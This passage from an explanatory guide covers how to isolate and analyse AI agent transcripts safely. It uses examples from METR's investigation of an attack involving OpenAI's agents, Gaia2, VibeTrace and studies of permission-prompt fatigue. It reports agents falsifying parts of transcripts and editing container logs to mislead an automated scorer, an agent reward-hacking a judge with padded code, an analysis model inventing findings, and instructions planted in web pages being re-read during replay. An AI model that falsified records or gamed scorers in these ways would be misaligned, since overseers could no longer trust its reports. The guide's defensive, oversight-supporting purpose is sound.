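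When a scanner reads whole transcripts, Hawk stores a reference to the transcript with the result instead of a copy, so a colleague who opens the result sees the transcript only if they have permission to view the original evaluation.

Operators can enable an override that lets a user scan across companies, though not in the broad scans. METR's *Security* also lists some known gaps. The proxy can store the full text of each request, including the transcript in a scanner's request. Before it releases a stored request, Hawk checks whether the model that received the request reveals its full reasoning, but it doesn't check the model that wrote the transcript, so the stored request could contain reasoning that a company keeps confidential. METR notes that the person who ran the scan can usually see those transcripts anyway.

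The proxy in Ana's design creates the same kind of copy if it logs what it forwards. The group can set it to record only the time, size and trace number of each request, or protect its log as carefully as the archive database.

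## What isolation leaves unprotected

Even if no worker escapes, no key leaks, and the broker rejects every malformed message, the group using Ana's design can still reach a wrong conclusion about the 500 runs. A sandbox protects the machine that opens a trace, but it doesn't make the trace accurate.

### False and incomplete records

Isolation does not stop a falsified transcript from misleading the analyst who reads it. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the attack on Hugging Face, three researchers reviewed about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI's agents. They found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them, on a small scale. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated aim was to mislead an automated scorer, not a person, but such falsehoods can mislead an analyst too. The changes METR found were easy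 to recognise, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Most of the transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because containers had reset during the runs.

It helps to record the run somewhere the agent can't reach. Some of OpenAI's agents edited log files inside their own containers, but this didn't change the transcripts METR read, because OpenAI recorded those by a different mechanism. But a separate recorder will also store any false information it receives.

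*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes collecting evidence from the services that receive an agent's tool calls. For each call, the service signs a receipt for what it observed, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it to a public log. If the weather office in the earlier example did this, its receipt would confirm that an agent had asked for a certain page at a certain time. A receipt with no matching entry in the trace would reveal an omission. But the scheme works only with services that take part, and it can't cover anything the agent did without contacting one.

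| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's signature on a log | Someone with the sender's key signed these exact bytes | That the log was accurate when the sender signed it |
| A log recorded outside the agent's reach | The agent didn't edit the entries afterwards | That the recorder received true information, or all of it |
| A receipt from the service that took the call | The service says it received this request | Why the agent made the request, or whether the reply was correct |
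| A public log that only accepts additions | Nobody has quietly changed or removed a published entry | That someone published every entry |
| A second record of the same events | Where the two records disagree, and roughly how much one of them lacks | Anything that both records missed |

METR used a second record to estimate how much its transcripts left out. The agents had exchanged messages through OpenAI's package server, which kept its own copies. METR picked 100 of these messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that sent each one. It found the action for 93 and a likely author for six more. Ana's group could do the same on a smaller scale by asking the sender for records from another system, such as the model provider's list of requests, and checking a sample against the transcripts.

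No evidence in the table can confirm that a model's account of its own work is true. A signature from the model's provider could prove that the model wrote "Station data checked, the figure is right", but not that it had checked the data.

### Tasks that need more privileges

Ana may have to do more than read the trace to find out why a run failed. For example, if a tool returned an error at message 41 of run 17, she can change the tool's reply and continue the run from there to see whether the agent would have succeeded if the tool had worked.

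*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks in simulated phone apps, such as email and a calendar. Its interface lets a developer viewing a trace jump back to an earlier event, edit the agent's thought or tool call, and replay the task from that point. This works because each simulated app keeps its data in memory, and the environment behaves identically whenever it starts from the same state with the same random seed.

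A replay needs almost everything that isolation takes away from the trace parser. It runs the agent's code, calls a model and uses tools that can change things. Gaia2's platform marks each tool as read-only or able to write, so the group can see which tools it has to simulate first. The platform can also connect to real outside services, and then a replayed "send email" would send a second email to a real person. If a web page in the first 40 messages contained an instruction for the agent, the agent will also read that instruction again, with working tools.

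The group should therefore replay runs in a microVM that it starts from a clean copy and deletes afterwards. The microVM contains the agent's code, invented data and simulated tools, and it reaches the model only through a proxy that holds the key. Up to the edited step, the tools can return the results stored in the trace. After that, if the agent requests a page that the trace doesn't contain, the replay has to stop or return an invented one.

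A replay shows only what could have happened, and a single replay is weak evidence even of that. The simulated environment is repeatable, but a model's output is usually partly random, so Froger and colleagues ran every task three times. Ana should replay run 17 several times with the original error and several times with the working tool, then compare the success rates.

Re-scoring requires the scorer's code, the correct answers and sometimes a model that acts as a judge. The group should install the scorer from the benchmark's publisher instead of running one named in a log. The correct answers are also worth protecting, because a benchmark loses its value once agents can find them.

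Even a well-isolated scorer can be wrong. Gaia2's scorer compares the agent's changes with a reference solution and uses a model to judge free text. On 450 human-labelled runs, it agreed with the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a model judge alone. But when Froger and colleagues used an early version of the scorer to train an agent, the agent learned to fill its answers with strings of increasingly complex code, which led the judge to accept wrong answers. They fixed this by adding a check on the answer's style. A group that re-scores old runs should read some of the passes as well as the failures.

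Links and attachments call for smaller exceptions. The table lists what each task needs and where the group can provide it.

| Task | What the group must grant | Disposable environment |
|---|---|---|
| Replay from a chosen step | The agent's code, a model, working tools | A microVM with simulated tools and invented data, and a proxy for the model |
| Re-score a run | The scorer's code, the correct answers, perhaps a judge model | A microVM with no network beyond a proxy for the judge, which returns only a score |
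| Follow a link | A browser and internet access | A virtual machine outside the office network, with no logins or group files |
| Open an attachment | The program for that type of file | A virtual machine with no network and only that file |

A linked page may have changed since the agent's visit, so the copy in the trace is usually better evidence of what the agent saw. A spreadsheet may need a full office program, which is far too large to trust but can do little harm on a machine that holds nothing else. Anything these machines return is as untrusted as a parser's output, so it should pass through the broker too.

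### Findings that leave the sandbox

Ana's group needs to use its results outside the sandbox, and a label on the approved list can leave even if it is wrong. Suppose 40 runs failed because of a broken tool, and another 20 failed for a different reason but were labeled "tool error" by mistake. A dashboard then shows 60 tool errors, and the group may spend a week on the tool without noticing what caused the other 20 failures.

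Untrusted output can do more lasting damage in a training set. Many groups train models on successful runs, so a run that falsely records a success can teach the next model to cheat in the same way. A finding in a bug report reaches a developer at another organisation who may not know it came from an untrusted log.

Some tools now turn findings into instructions for other agents. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, which lets a developer restart a coding agent's run from an earlier step and then distils the correction into a "skill", a written lesson that later agents load. On 20 test tasks, agents with these skills used 23% fewer input tokens and solved 68% of the tasks instead of 65%. The gain in solved tasks is small, but the lower token use gives developers a good reason to adopt the system. However, a false trace that shapes a skill can influence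 later runs that the trace's author never saw.

Before VibeTrace adds a skill, a language model rates the lesson on whether it is reusable, informative and safe. That model reads the same trace, so the trace may mislead it too. VibeTrace also stores the trace and feedback behind every change to a skill, which is a more dependable protection. If the group later finds that a trace was false, it can look up and remove the skills that came from that trace.

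*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) keeps a similar trail for human reviewers. Its program copies an agent's messages and tool results unchanged, and a model then groups them and links each conclusion to the actions and files that support it. Reviewers can follow the links back to the original records and tell what the program copied from what the model inferred. Live capture may miss some tool activity, so the program also keeps the session's whole transcript.

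Ana's group already saves a run number and a supporting message with each finding. It can also record whether a parser, a model or a person produced the finding, and send all three details wherever the finding goes. A known error rate may be enough for findings shown on a dashboard. Before the group trains a model on the findings, someone should read the supporting messages for a sample of them.

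A person can also copy an attack out of the sandbox. Suppose a trace shows that an agent fixed a missing library with an installation command. Ana pastes the command into her own terminal to see whether it works, and it runs under her account, with access to her keys. The sandbox around the viewer can't prevent this, even though the viewer worked correctly.

People are poor at spotting dangerous commands when they see many harmless ones. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Ana, and Anthropic published the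 result to promote an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But an analyst reading the 300th log of the week has also seen many harmless commands. The group can give the analysts a terminal inside a disposable machine and make it the normal place to try anything from a trace.

### When the traces are confidential

So far Ana's group has been protecting itself from the traces. The owner of confidential traces worries instead that the analyst will leak them. Transcripts can contain customers' data, unreleased research and reasoning that a company doesn't publish. A sandbox helps here too, but the provider of a hosted model still receives the text, as Anthropic notes in its documentation for Claude Code.

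OpenAI dealt with this by having the investigators work at its offices. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days there over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They received transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, which companies rarely show to outsiders, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems, so they had to request each set of data. They also couldn't run experiments on the main model involved, which OpenAI had withdrawn even from its own researchers.

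The most serious drawback was incomplete data. On the first two visits, METR worked with at most about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. These turned out to cover only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. METR was willing to publish its findings with a warning about this, but OpenAI invited the team back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR had already seen. METR did not learn until this third visit that agents had falsified some records. A report based on the earlier data would probably have left that out.

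METR also had far too much to read. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), so METR gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents used roughly $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI and wrote well over a thousand pages. METR calls them "often-unreliable". One left out a large amount of data when it drew up an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it described an agent's change to a Hugging Face project without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive.

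About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves GPT-5.6 Sol. METR didn't see the model lie in the analysis but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if the model had. More time would have allowed more checking by hand, though METR says people alone could not have done the work in six days.

OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication and allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR paraphrased others, including some passages whose meaning it wasn't sure of. After leaving the building, the team couldn't recheck the transcripts, and in a few places METR admits that it doesn't know how an episode ended. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it, but readers can't confirm this.

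METR also admits that its concern that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions. It stands by its conclusions, but a company that controls access has this influence even if it never tries to use it.

Someone negotiating similar access could avoid some of these problems. The most useful first request is a second record for measuring how complete the data is, since METR's estimate of what was missing led to the larger set of transcripts. The owner could also preserve the analysts' working environment between visits and let them submit further questions after they leave, with staff checking each answer before it goes out. That would protect the text as well as an office visit does and cost much less than another trip.

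### Why people turn protections off

Isolation takes time to set up, and it removes features that analysts like. *Playing in the Sandbox* (2025) observed seven developers who had already used seccomp, the Linux filter for system calls, as they tried to sandbox a program. It concludes that seccomp is hard to understand and use correctly even for developers with this experience, and that this is one reason few programs use it. *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (2024) found that the package gmid needed 549 lines of code for seccomp but only 28 for Capsicum and 96 for Pledge and Unveil, the equivalents on two other operating systems. Some developers copied their filters from other programs.

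People often stop paying attention to a protection once it is in place. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than the others, so warning people about the danger may not be enough.

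Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found similar habits among 107 software practitioners. About a fifth approved requests by default, and a third had become less careful over time. One developer complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Both surveys relied on self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

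Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests and start 25% of interactive sessions in a mode that skips the requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Skipping the requests is clearer evidence, because it turns the protection off.

The usual reply is that safe defaults reduce the burden, because a program can request permission far less often if a sandbox already prevents the worst outcomes. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents were more willing to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

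This reply is convincing only if the sandbox covers what people think it covers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox works only if the sandbox is configured correctly. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but its file tools and some extensions still run directly on the user's computer. Three of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed paid less attention when working in a controlled environment. It is reasonable to worry less about damage the sandbox prevents, but an analyst who relaxes may also stop questioning the findings.

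Another objection is that sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. A log viewer's needs rarely change, so its developers could write the restrictions once and turn them on for everyone. Ana would never have to learn seccomp or answer a permission request.

Exceptions to the sandbox need to be designed as carefully as the sandbox itself. If the only way to see a remote image or open a spreadsheet is to turn the sandbox off, someone with 500 logs to read will eventually turn it off and may forget to turn it back on. A button that opens the item in a disposable machine would take a few seconds longer than opening it directly, but the sandbox could stay on.
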